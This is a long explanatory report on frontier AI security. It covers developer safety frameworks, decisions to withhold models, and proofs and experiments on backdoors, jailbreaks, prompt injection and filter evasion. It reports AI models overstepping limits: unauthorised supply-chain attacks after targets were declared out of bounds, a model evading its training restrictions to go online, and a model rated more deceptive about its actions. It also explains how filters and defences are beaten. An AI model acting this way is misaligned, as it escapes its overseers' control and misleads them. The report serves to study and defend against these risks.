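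Anthropic argues that risk depends on every developer. If it paused to build better defences while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument doesn't apply if Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise depends on Anthropic's own judgement of its lead.

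The recommended level of security can also depend on politics. Anthropic would set it to match the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Companies or states inside the regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. That could save a great deal of money, but it would make the threat model depend on an agreement that one of the parties might break.

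### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. The level 2 target for weapons was lower than Anthropic's ASL-3, which was meant to keep out organised criminals and terrorists as well as opportunists. Google DeepMind addressed its recommendations to the whole field, because one developer's security protects society less if another's equally dangerous model is easy to steal.

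The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mostly lists the types of security control that a highly capable model needs, such as access restrictions and supplier checks. It doesn't match them to classes of attacker. An outsider could ask whether OpenAI had put each control in place, but couldn't tell from the list whether OpenAI expected the controls to stop an intelligence service.

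### Choosing which harms to track

A developer also has to decide which harms its tests and safeguards will address. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI gave five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

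Under this version, OpenAI tracked biological risks and stopped tracking persuasion. The table applies the criteria to both, with illustrative answers that are not OpenAI's own scoring.

| Criterion | A novice makes a known biological weapon | A campaign uses AI to sway millions of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: can one trace how AI would lead to the harm? | Yes; the model guides the novice through steps that would otherwise need an expert | Yes; the model writes a different message for each voter |
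| Measurable: do tests closely track the dangerous ability? | Largely; experts can grade the model's instructions and troubleshooting | Partly; experiments can measure changed opinions, but not the harm to a country |
| Severe: could it reach OpenAI's threshold? | Yes, if the disease spreads | Perhaps, but it would be hard to attribute the damage to the campaign |
| Net new: was it out of reach with the tools of 2021? | Yes, for a novice | Doubtful; political campaigns already did this, at greater cost |
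| Instantaneous or irremediable: is the harm immediate or impossible to undo? | Yes; people may be infected before anyone notices | Usually not; opponents can reply, and voters can change their minds |

The last two criteria are the main grounds for excluding persuasion, and both are debatable. AI might make a campaign cheap enough for a small group to do what used to take a government, which arguably counts as new. An election result may also stand for years after voters have changed their minds.

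Other developers covered different harms. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2025 commitments because it thought the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". It put cyberattacks in an intermediate group that it would investigate without setting a fixed threshold. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Three developers with access to much the same research made different choices, which suggests that the criteria leave much to judgement.

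### Objections and replies

The attackers that ASL-3 did not cover may be the ones who most want the weights. A rival state has the hardware to run them and could save years of work by stealing them, while a hacktivist has little use for weights that need a data centre to run.

Some evidence suggests that well-resourced actors want these models' capabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning* reports that these included propaganda by state-sponsored groups and an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to reproduce a model's capabilities by distillation. Distillation is a form of model extraction that needs only the model's answers, not its weights. The campaign involved one of Anthropic's most capable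 models. In 2024, Anthropic had removed protection against distillation from its ASL-2 standard because the models under that standard were not yet dangerous enough to need it.

Developers can reply that they exclude these attackers because the model is not capable enough to help them much. This argument is sound for a weak model but stops holding as models improve. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives an example from biology. The company aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices, because those models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For its current models, as NDTV quotes it, the company "cannot make that same assurance", and it has restricted more kinds of biological query. An exclusion that relies on a model's limits should therefore name the model and end when a more capable one replaces it.

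Developers also argue that promising to stop a leading state would be dishonest if nobody knows how to do it. That is fair, and customers and governments are better off knowing about the gap, but disclosing it doesn't make the risk acceptable. A developer can reasonably proceed if it excludes states because theft by them would do little harm. If the reason is that it can't stop them, the harm may be as large as ever, and someone still has to decide whether the model is worth the risk.

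Anthropic is trying to extend its defences against misuse through its products to more capable attackers. As a step towards staying ahead of state-sponsored teams, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks the goal as complete in October 2026, with an automated system that the company compared with its bounties on biological weapons. Beating bounty hunters is useful, but the comparison didn't include a large full-time team of the kind a state could assign.

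The objection to OpenAI's criteria is that a risk doesn't become smaller because nobody has a good test for it, and a grave harm that is hard to measure may deserve more attention for that reason. OpenAI could answer that a threshold is useless if no test can show that a model has crossed it. Its 2025 framework also had a second list, for research into capabilities that could cause severe harm but didn't yet meet the criteria. Persuasion was not on that list. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and use, and by investigating influence operations. These measures may catch abuse after a model's release, but they don't require anyone to test its persuasive ability beforehand.

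### What independent assessors found

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

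Most developers in the assessment scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If a developer doesn't define this, an outsider can't check whether it left out an attacker or a harm because the risk was small or because covering it was expensive.

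Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened commitments without clear justification, and they point out that outsiders can't judge such changes without a log of them and the reasons for them. Anthropic weakened its standard on insiders, but it handled the change better by publishing the date and its reasons, so anyone can dispute them.

They also warned that developers who measure risk against their competitors could lower standards together. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which came later, allows such comparisons. If one plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic must also say when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

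GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is cautiously favourable in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, and it values the new risk reports. But it notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and it fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic requires itself to obtain a full external review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report omits information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic's trust can ask for a review in other cases.

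Attackers that the defences do not cover remain a threat. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back a release for six weeks. Such a delay gives a developer time to improve its safeguards, but the weights exist as soon as training ends, so a thief could steal them before the launch.

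## Withholding a system when the residual risk is too high

Anthropic delayed a release by six weeks, but an organisation can also withhold a system indefinitely or decide not to build it. The argument for doing so applies when nobody can rule out an attack and the organisation couldn't bear the consequences of a single success. To avoid those consequences, it has to keep the model away from whatever the attacker wants or, if the danger lies in the model itself, from the attacker.

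### The NCSC's test

David C advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, then look at the risk that remains. If a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, he writes, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". He wants risk owners as well as engineers to understand this, because they can't buy a product that removes the risk.

This test can give a different answer from a calculation of average losses. At the earlier rate of one expected leak every ten years, the email assistant has about a 39% chance of at least one leak within five years. A company can plan for that if a leak would cost it £200,000. If a leak would ruin the company, it should first look for a design that makes the worst outcome bearable. If every such design leaves the assistant useless, the company should do without the assistant.

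David C also gives a historical reason to decide early. SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites had defences. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications. Refusing a connection is easier before employees and customers depend on it.

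### Agents in hostile settings

In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that there are "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" and that people should stop and think before deploying any agent.

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, starts from a model of decision-making that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots, who repeatedly observe, orient, decide and act. An enemy who wanted to corrupt a pilot's observations had to fool the radar physically. An AI agent observes emails and web pages, so an attacker only has to write one. The agent may also carry a planted instruction from one round of the loop to the next in its conversation history. Clearing the history removes the instruction, but also removes what the agent needs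 to remember.

Schneier and Raghavan conclude that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart email assistant answers suppliers without anyone verifying what it has read. A smart and secure one waits for a person to check. A fast and secure one is deliberately limited, perhaps to sending standard replies. Agents completed fewer tasks with CaMeL, which broadly supports this conclusion, but "pick any two" is probably too strict, since stronger models lost fewer tasks.

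Schneier's view had not softened by January 2026, when he and Raghavan wrote in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that resisting these attacks requires "fundamental advances in AI science". The low attack success rates that Anthropic published for Opus 5 six months later weaken the practical case against using agents for routine work, but they don't amount to such an advance.

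### Gartner's advice on AI browsers

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner told companies' security chiefs to "block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (Thurrott's *Gartner*). These browsers include ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. The reasons given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* include indirect prompt injection, mistaken purchases, company data sent to AI providers, and employees who let the browser complete their security training, so even a perfect defence against injection would not have met all of Gartner's concerns. Gartner expected some risk to remain in any case, and said organisations with a low tolerance for risk might need a longer block.

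Gartner meant the block on AI browsers to be temporary for most companies. In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, the Gartner analyst Dennis Xu described pilots that could follow once the tools were more secure. Companies would choose employees who understand AI well and give them low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. They would also decide explicitly whether the browser may connect to their email.

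Gartner's later advice on agents in general puts less weight on blocking. In April, Gartner (2026) called blocking or restricting agents "not a long-term solution". In May, Security Point Break (2026) reports, it criticised companies that treat agents as "either locked down or fully trusted". Gartner did not withdraw its advice on browsers in either statement, and a temporary block is compatible with both. But a company that still bans every agent because of the December report is no longer following Gartner's wider advice.

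### Withholding part of a system

Gartner's alternative is to match the controls to four levels of autonomy. For the email assistant, the levels might work as follows.

| Level | What the assistant may do | What the company withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Sort and summarise incoming mail | Suggesting or sending replies |
| Advise | Suggest a reply and the files to attach | Sending anything |
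| Act with approval | Send a reply that an employee has approved | Sending without approval |
| Act autonomously | Answer suppliers unattended | Nothing |

A company can also withhold the assistant from some of its users. For example, it might give the assistant to the purchasing department but not to the personnel department, whose mailboxes contain medical notes.

Staged access means starting with a pilot for a few users and adding more if nothing goes wrong. A pilot is good at exposing ordinary mistakes, such as attaching the wrong contract, because these happen without an attacker. It is much worse at measuring the risk of attack. A thief has little reason to target an assistant with ten users and may not know that it exists, so attacks could begin after the whole company has the assistant, even if there were none during the pilot. The company should pay testers to attack the assistant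 during the pilot.

### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI restricted the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra and shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that, with suitable tools and access, GPT-6 Astra could discover new vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model, but only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). Other customers could still use it for most of their work. The restriction depends on the safeguards on the public version, since a jailbreak might recover some of the withheld capabilities.

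Choosing users carefully doesn't help if the model exceeds its instructions. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes continued after testers told it that any target not on their list was out of bounds. The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in real use.

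OpenAI shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original news report didn't identify, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model had also improved at persisting with difficult tasks, and Mint describes a trade-off between that persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions.

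The different faults probably explain the different decisions. OpenAI could restrict GPT-6 Astra's cyber features because the danger came from a recognisable type of request. An agent that oversteps its authority or misreports its work could do so on any task, so removing a single feature would not prevent it.

A developer that cancels a model's release still faces risks from that model. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

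### Open weights and the gpt-oss test

Since a developer can't recall published weights, it has to judge before release what others might turn the model into. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case by making a harmful version itself. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

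They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. This cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to find errors in laboratory protocols, among other tasks. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

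They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below "High", its threshold for serious danger. They also compared the biology results with those of the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the most capable |
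| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Cybersecurity | Worse on hacking puzzles; no model succeeded in simulated networks without hints | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers found that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. These findings contributed to the decision to release the original model.

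This was a much better test than asking whether the published version refuses dangerous questions, since an attacker would remove the refusals first. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because the researchers didn't fine-tune those models for harm, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it probably was. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't try to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their estimate also describes what an attacker could do in 2025, and copies of the model will still exist when people have better tools and training methods.

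Researchers are trying to make open weights harder to alter in this way. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge as well as a willingness to answer. Wallace and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, which presents such filtering as a safeguard that resists tampering. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. This result doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the text on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing its dangerous parts. A model with a browser can also look up some of what a filter removed, and browsing was one of the two main reasons the fine-tuned model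 improved in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that if open models reached High, developers would need new methods, including ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks.

### Unapproved tools, rivals and lost benefits

Gartner argues against long-term blocking mainly because employees will get around it. Max Goss, one of its analysts, expects them to turn to "shadow AI", tools the company hasn't approved, which he considers far riskier. Restricting even simple agents too heavily has a similar effect on developers, according to ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail*. A ban can also be poorly targeted. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) objects that AI has already spread throughout companies' software, and Thurrott notes that Microsoft's Edge also meets Gartner's definition of an AI browser.

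A company can address much of this by controlling access to its data instead of trying to block every tool. In ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business*, Rob T Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warns about employees who give a browser access to their email. An attacker could then use hidden text to make the browser copy messages or set up a forwarding rule, without stealing a password. An administrator can refuse such access to company accounts, whichever browser the employee uses. Employees could still paste an email into an unapproved chatbot, so the company should also offer them an approved tool with fewer powers.

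One objection to withholding a model is that a rival will release a similar one anyway. OpenAI gave this some weight for gpt-oss, because withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equally capable one. Wallace and colleagues warn that if five developers in turn each release a model slightly more capable than the last, together they may carry open models past a threshold that no developer would have crossed in one step. They therefore recommend considering the absolute risk as well as the increase. The objection is weaker still for a company choosing an email assistant, since a competitor's leak wouldn't make the company's own leak any less harmful.

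Withholding a system also means losing its benefits. Lee says the productivity gains from AI browsers "are real", and a company that blocks them gives up time saved on routine work. It can keep some of that benefit by using an assistant that only suggests replies. The fair comparison is therefore between the full system and the most useful version whose worst failure the company could bear. Unlike a leak, a refusal can also be reversed when defences improve.

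### When to refuse the email assistant

On this view, the company in the running example could deploy its assistant. Losing a price list would be expensive, but the company would survive, and it could deny the assistant access to the payroll and its most sensitive contracts.

A refuge for people escaping domestic violence should refuse the same product if it would read outside mail, search the refuge's files and send replies unattended. An abuser could send a message containing an instruction to find a resident's address. One successful attack might get her killed, and neither insurance nor a low average success rate would make that risk acceptable. Having staff approve each reply would help, but a tired employee could miss an address hidden in a draft. The refuge could still use a separate assistant to answer questions about donations and opening hours, provided it has no access to residents'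 records or to the mailboxes where staff discuss them. If the supplier can't keep the assistant separate from those records and mailboxes, staff should keep answering the mail themselves.

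## Is prevention impossible, or not yet achieved?

The refuge's refusal and the company's decision to accept the risk of a leak both rest on the claim that nobody can prevent attacks that use planted instructions. If someone built a model that reliably ignored such instructions, the refuge could reconsider and the company could install a fix. If the claim is true only of today's products, a team that treats it as permanent will accept the risk too early and stop looking for a fix.

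People who claim that prevention is impossible appeal to mathematical proofs, to the way language models work, or to past failures of defences. Proofs are the strongest support, but they apply only to systems that meet their assumptions. Arguments based on how language models work hold only until someone changes the design, and past failures do not prove that the next defence will fail.

### Backdoors that no test can find

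Suppose a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest firm could keep a secret key to that model. The firm could then use the key to get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. Without the key, no test that runs in a feasible time can tell the model from an honest one. The proof assumes that standard cryptography is secure, so finding the backdoor would be about as hard as breaking a code that experts consider unbreakable.

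The proof comes in two versions. The first covers any classifier but assumes that the bank can only run the model and look at its answers. The second holds even if the bank inspects the weights and the training data, but it covers only a few simple training methods, which are not the ones behind language models. Both versions assume that the attacker trains the model. The more common worry is an outsider who plants web pages and hopes that a developer will collect them as training data. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data alone would stay undetectable, because statistical checks can expose it.

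*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) concluded that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. A security team could easily have classified that risk as unpreventable. But *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it.

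They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers, with totals that wrap round like the hours on a clock. The program gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the defender picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out $u$. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the defender repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result. This works even if the program gives the wrong answer for $x+y$, because the defender never asks for that sum directly.

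This method works on a trained model only if the true answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as lying close to a linear or polynomial function. The right reply to a supplier's email follows no such pattern, so the method doesn't yet help with language models. Still, the 2022 proof ruled out detecting backdoors and left other defences open. For every other proof in this area, it also matters which defences the proof rules out.

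### Behaviour that training suppresses

A widely cited theorem about jailbreaks comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone types anything. Safety training can make it tiny. But a model adapts to the text it has read so far, and every sentence that the bad component would be more likely to write shifts the balance towards that component. Suppose each such sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about $e^{\beta}$. The bad component then takes over after roughly

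$$n \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

sentences. (The full theorem adds a term for how closely the model must match the bad component.) Because of the logarithm, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only $6.9/\beta$ sentences to the prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at between 5 and 20 for Meta's LLaMA models. At a value of 10, the extra protection is less than one sentence. For one mild trait in Llama 2 13B chat, they estimated that about three sentences would be enough, and the model's behaviour changed at roughly that length.

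If training has made a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can bring it back. The usual precautions only make the required prompt longer. Standing instructions to behave well increase the required length in proportion to their own, and choosing the best of several answers increases it even less.

The theorem depends on the mixture describing a real model fairly. Nobody can extract the mixture's components, so Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions with specially trained stand-ins. They also assume fixed weights and an attacker who can write a long enough prompt, and they note that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model. The theorem doesn't apply to behaviour that a developer has removed completely, making $\alpha$ zero. Researchers who filter dangerous material out of training data are aiming at something like this, though a test can't easily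 distinguish zero from a very small value.

### Filters around the model

Many developers also use a separate filter to check the text going into or out of the model. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that judges the output by its meaning. If the user can get the model to encode its answer, any innocent-looking output might be an encoded forbidden answer. A filter that doesn't know the encoding must therefore block everything or nothing. The argument depends on the model following the encoding instructions accurately, which models often can't do alone but may manage with a tool for running code.

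Glukhov and colleagues also draw on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable, so no filter could catch all malicious code. They admit that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. More practically, they point out that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and then combine them into something harmful, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time would miss.

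Filters that read the user's prompt have a different weakness, which Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) derive from cryptography in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. A time-lock puzzle is a message that nobody can open without doing a set amount of computation. If the filter runs much faster than the model, an attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that the model has time to open but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

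The proof needs a model that looks for such puzzles and obeys what it finds inside. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct is contrived. They show that some possible models defeat every fast filter, but not that any product on sale does. They point out, however, that artificial-looking flaws have led to real thefts, such as a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that took over $60 million. They also prove that an output filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, when the harm is hard to recognise from the answer. They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make it safe. This conclusion doesn't cover filters that read the internals, and it goes further than the theorem, which concerns particular constructed models.

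A third kind of filter rewrites dangerous prompts into safe ones. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that it can't have all of these properties:

- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It rewrites similar prompts in similar ways.
- It makes every prompt safe.

Suppose a prompt counts as safe if its danger score is below 0.5, and the filter must leave safe prompts alone. It must then leave alone every prompt in a series that scores 0.49, 0.499 and so on, approaching a prompt that scores exactly 0.5. Since the filter treats similar prompts alike, it must also leave the 0.5 prompt alone, even though that prompt isn't safe. A borderline prompt may not matter much, but Bhatt and colleagues show that if the danger rises steeply enough beyond it, some clearly unsafe prompts also get through.

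Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real product, and most products don't satisfy them. A filter that refuses any prompt above a threshold can treat two very similar prompts differently, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, changes to the model's architecture, filters on the output and human review.

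### What the proofs leave possible for a whole system

None of these proofs shows that a whole system must fail against a stated harm. Suppose the harm is a stranger obtaining the company's price list by email. If the session that reads the stranger's message has no access to the list, and nothing from that session reaches one that does, no wording can make the assistant send it. The theorems still hold, so the model may contain bad behaviour and a filter may miss the attack, but neither failure exposes the list. The assistant is less useful as a result, since it can't quote prices to new customers.

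The proofs matter more for jailbreaks, where the developer has no tool to disconnect. But the developer can choose who uses the model, monitor their requests, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring, which they describe as the normal way for computer security to handle problems it can't solve outright.

### One stream of tokens

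David C's contrast with SQL injection rests on current language models having no separate channel for instructions. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), made the same point at a conference in June 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. Fogel advised organisations on what to do until models and the software around them can enforce firm boundaries, wording that does not rule out a fix.

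Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a theorem. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for all text. The word "send" produces the same numbers in the company's instructions as in a stranger's email. Later layers of the model mix the tokens together. Pant and colleagues ask how reliably anyone could tell, from those internal numbers, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

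$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two groups of numbers are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At 0.98, even the best possible method for guessing which group a number came from would be wrong 1% of the time.

An attacker can encode the same request in endless ways, and training can cover only a finite number of them. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared part of the model can guarantee that the model's decisions about tools depend only on what outside text means, not on how it is encoded.

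This result is weaker than it sounds. The overlap is obvious in the first layer, but Pant and colleagues assume it in the later layers, where the model makes its decisions. A model with no guarantee could also still fail very rarely. Their property differs somewhat from resistance to prompt injection, since a model that sent the price list to anyone who asked, however they encoded the request, would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave decisions about tools to a program outside the model. CaMeL, which has a separate interpreter, seems to be one of these.

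Pant and colleagues compare the problem to an older one in ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers learned to write data that the machine would run as a program. Engineers needed about three decades to contain this, using methods such as hardware that blocks data from running as code and programming languages that rule out the underlying mistake. The comparison seems to suggest that prevention is not yet achieved rather than impossible, although a similar delay would leave systems such as email assistants without a fix for decades.

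### Building the separation into the model

In the hardware solution, each block of memory carries a label that an attacker's data can't forge, and the processor won't run anything with the wrong label. Delimiters in a prompt provide neither protection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (June 2026) lists stronger forms of delimiter as research directions, such as typed regions of the prompt and blocks of data that the model can't treat as instructions. It describes the difficulty as making such labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

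Labelling text by its source should be fairly easy, since the software around the model knows which text came from an email. Ensuring that the model treats labelled text only as data is harder. If the model only learns to do this through training, an attacker can search for wording that the training didn't cover. If the design blocks labelled text from influencing any choice of tool, the protection doesn't depend on what the model has learned, but the assistant can't look up an invoice when a supplier emails to ask about it.

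Evidence on learned separation is discouraging. Two research defences, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, train a model to keep to the user's task when the data contains instructions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke both in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of their attacks imitated trusted text, so the training hadn't stopped the models from mistaking data for trusted text. The results are much weaker evidence about separation that the architecture enforces.

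Even perfect labels would not remove all of the difficulty. Suppose a supplier asks the company to send a contract to a new accountant. A genuine request and a fraudulent one could use exactly the same words. The assistant would know from the label that the request came from outside, but, like a human clerk, it would still have trouble deciding whether to grant it.

Enforcement outside the model can also fail. Fogel described attacks in which a list of permitted commands made the attacker's job easier, because it already included the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, an agent's output changed the limits of its sandbox. Engineers can correct these mistakes, but a company shouldn't assume that a boundary works just because it is outside the model.

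### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, so the study had no single company behind it. They used four kinds of attacker that adapted to the defence:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text.
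- Reinforcement learning trains a language model on the results of its own attempts.
- Search methods keep the most promising attempts and have a language model vary them.
- People tried to break the defences in an online competition with over 500 participants.

For most of the defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. In a standard test with fixed attacks, for example, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of attacks, and Meta SecAlign let through 2%. The next table gives the success rates of the researchers' automated attacks.

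| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the prompt | Spotlighting, which marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Changes the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Changes the prompt | RPO, which adds wording optimised against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Trains the model | Circuit Breakers, aimed at jailbreaks | 100% |
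| Trains the model | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Trains the model | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Filters text | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check | Data Sentinel, which sees whether outside text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| Runs a hidden check | MELON, which runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

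People did better still. On a selected set of scenarios, the competition's participants between them beat every one, while the automated search beat 69%.

These figures show whether a determined attacker can break a defence, not how often a real attack on a company would work. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and attackers facing a filter could see how confident it was. Someone who can only send emails to a company learns far less. The researchers also warn against comparing rates between defences, because the tests differed. Even for one defence, the result depends on the attack. Pant and colleagues cite another study in which a different method beat Circuit Breakers 54.2% of the time, compared with 100% here.

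A test in which the attacker can't adapt may therefore be very weak evidence that a system is secure. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees the defender's answers and changes its approach. When they counted only the attacker's first attempt, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. A supplier could truthfully publish that figure even if its product were vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

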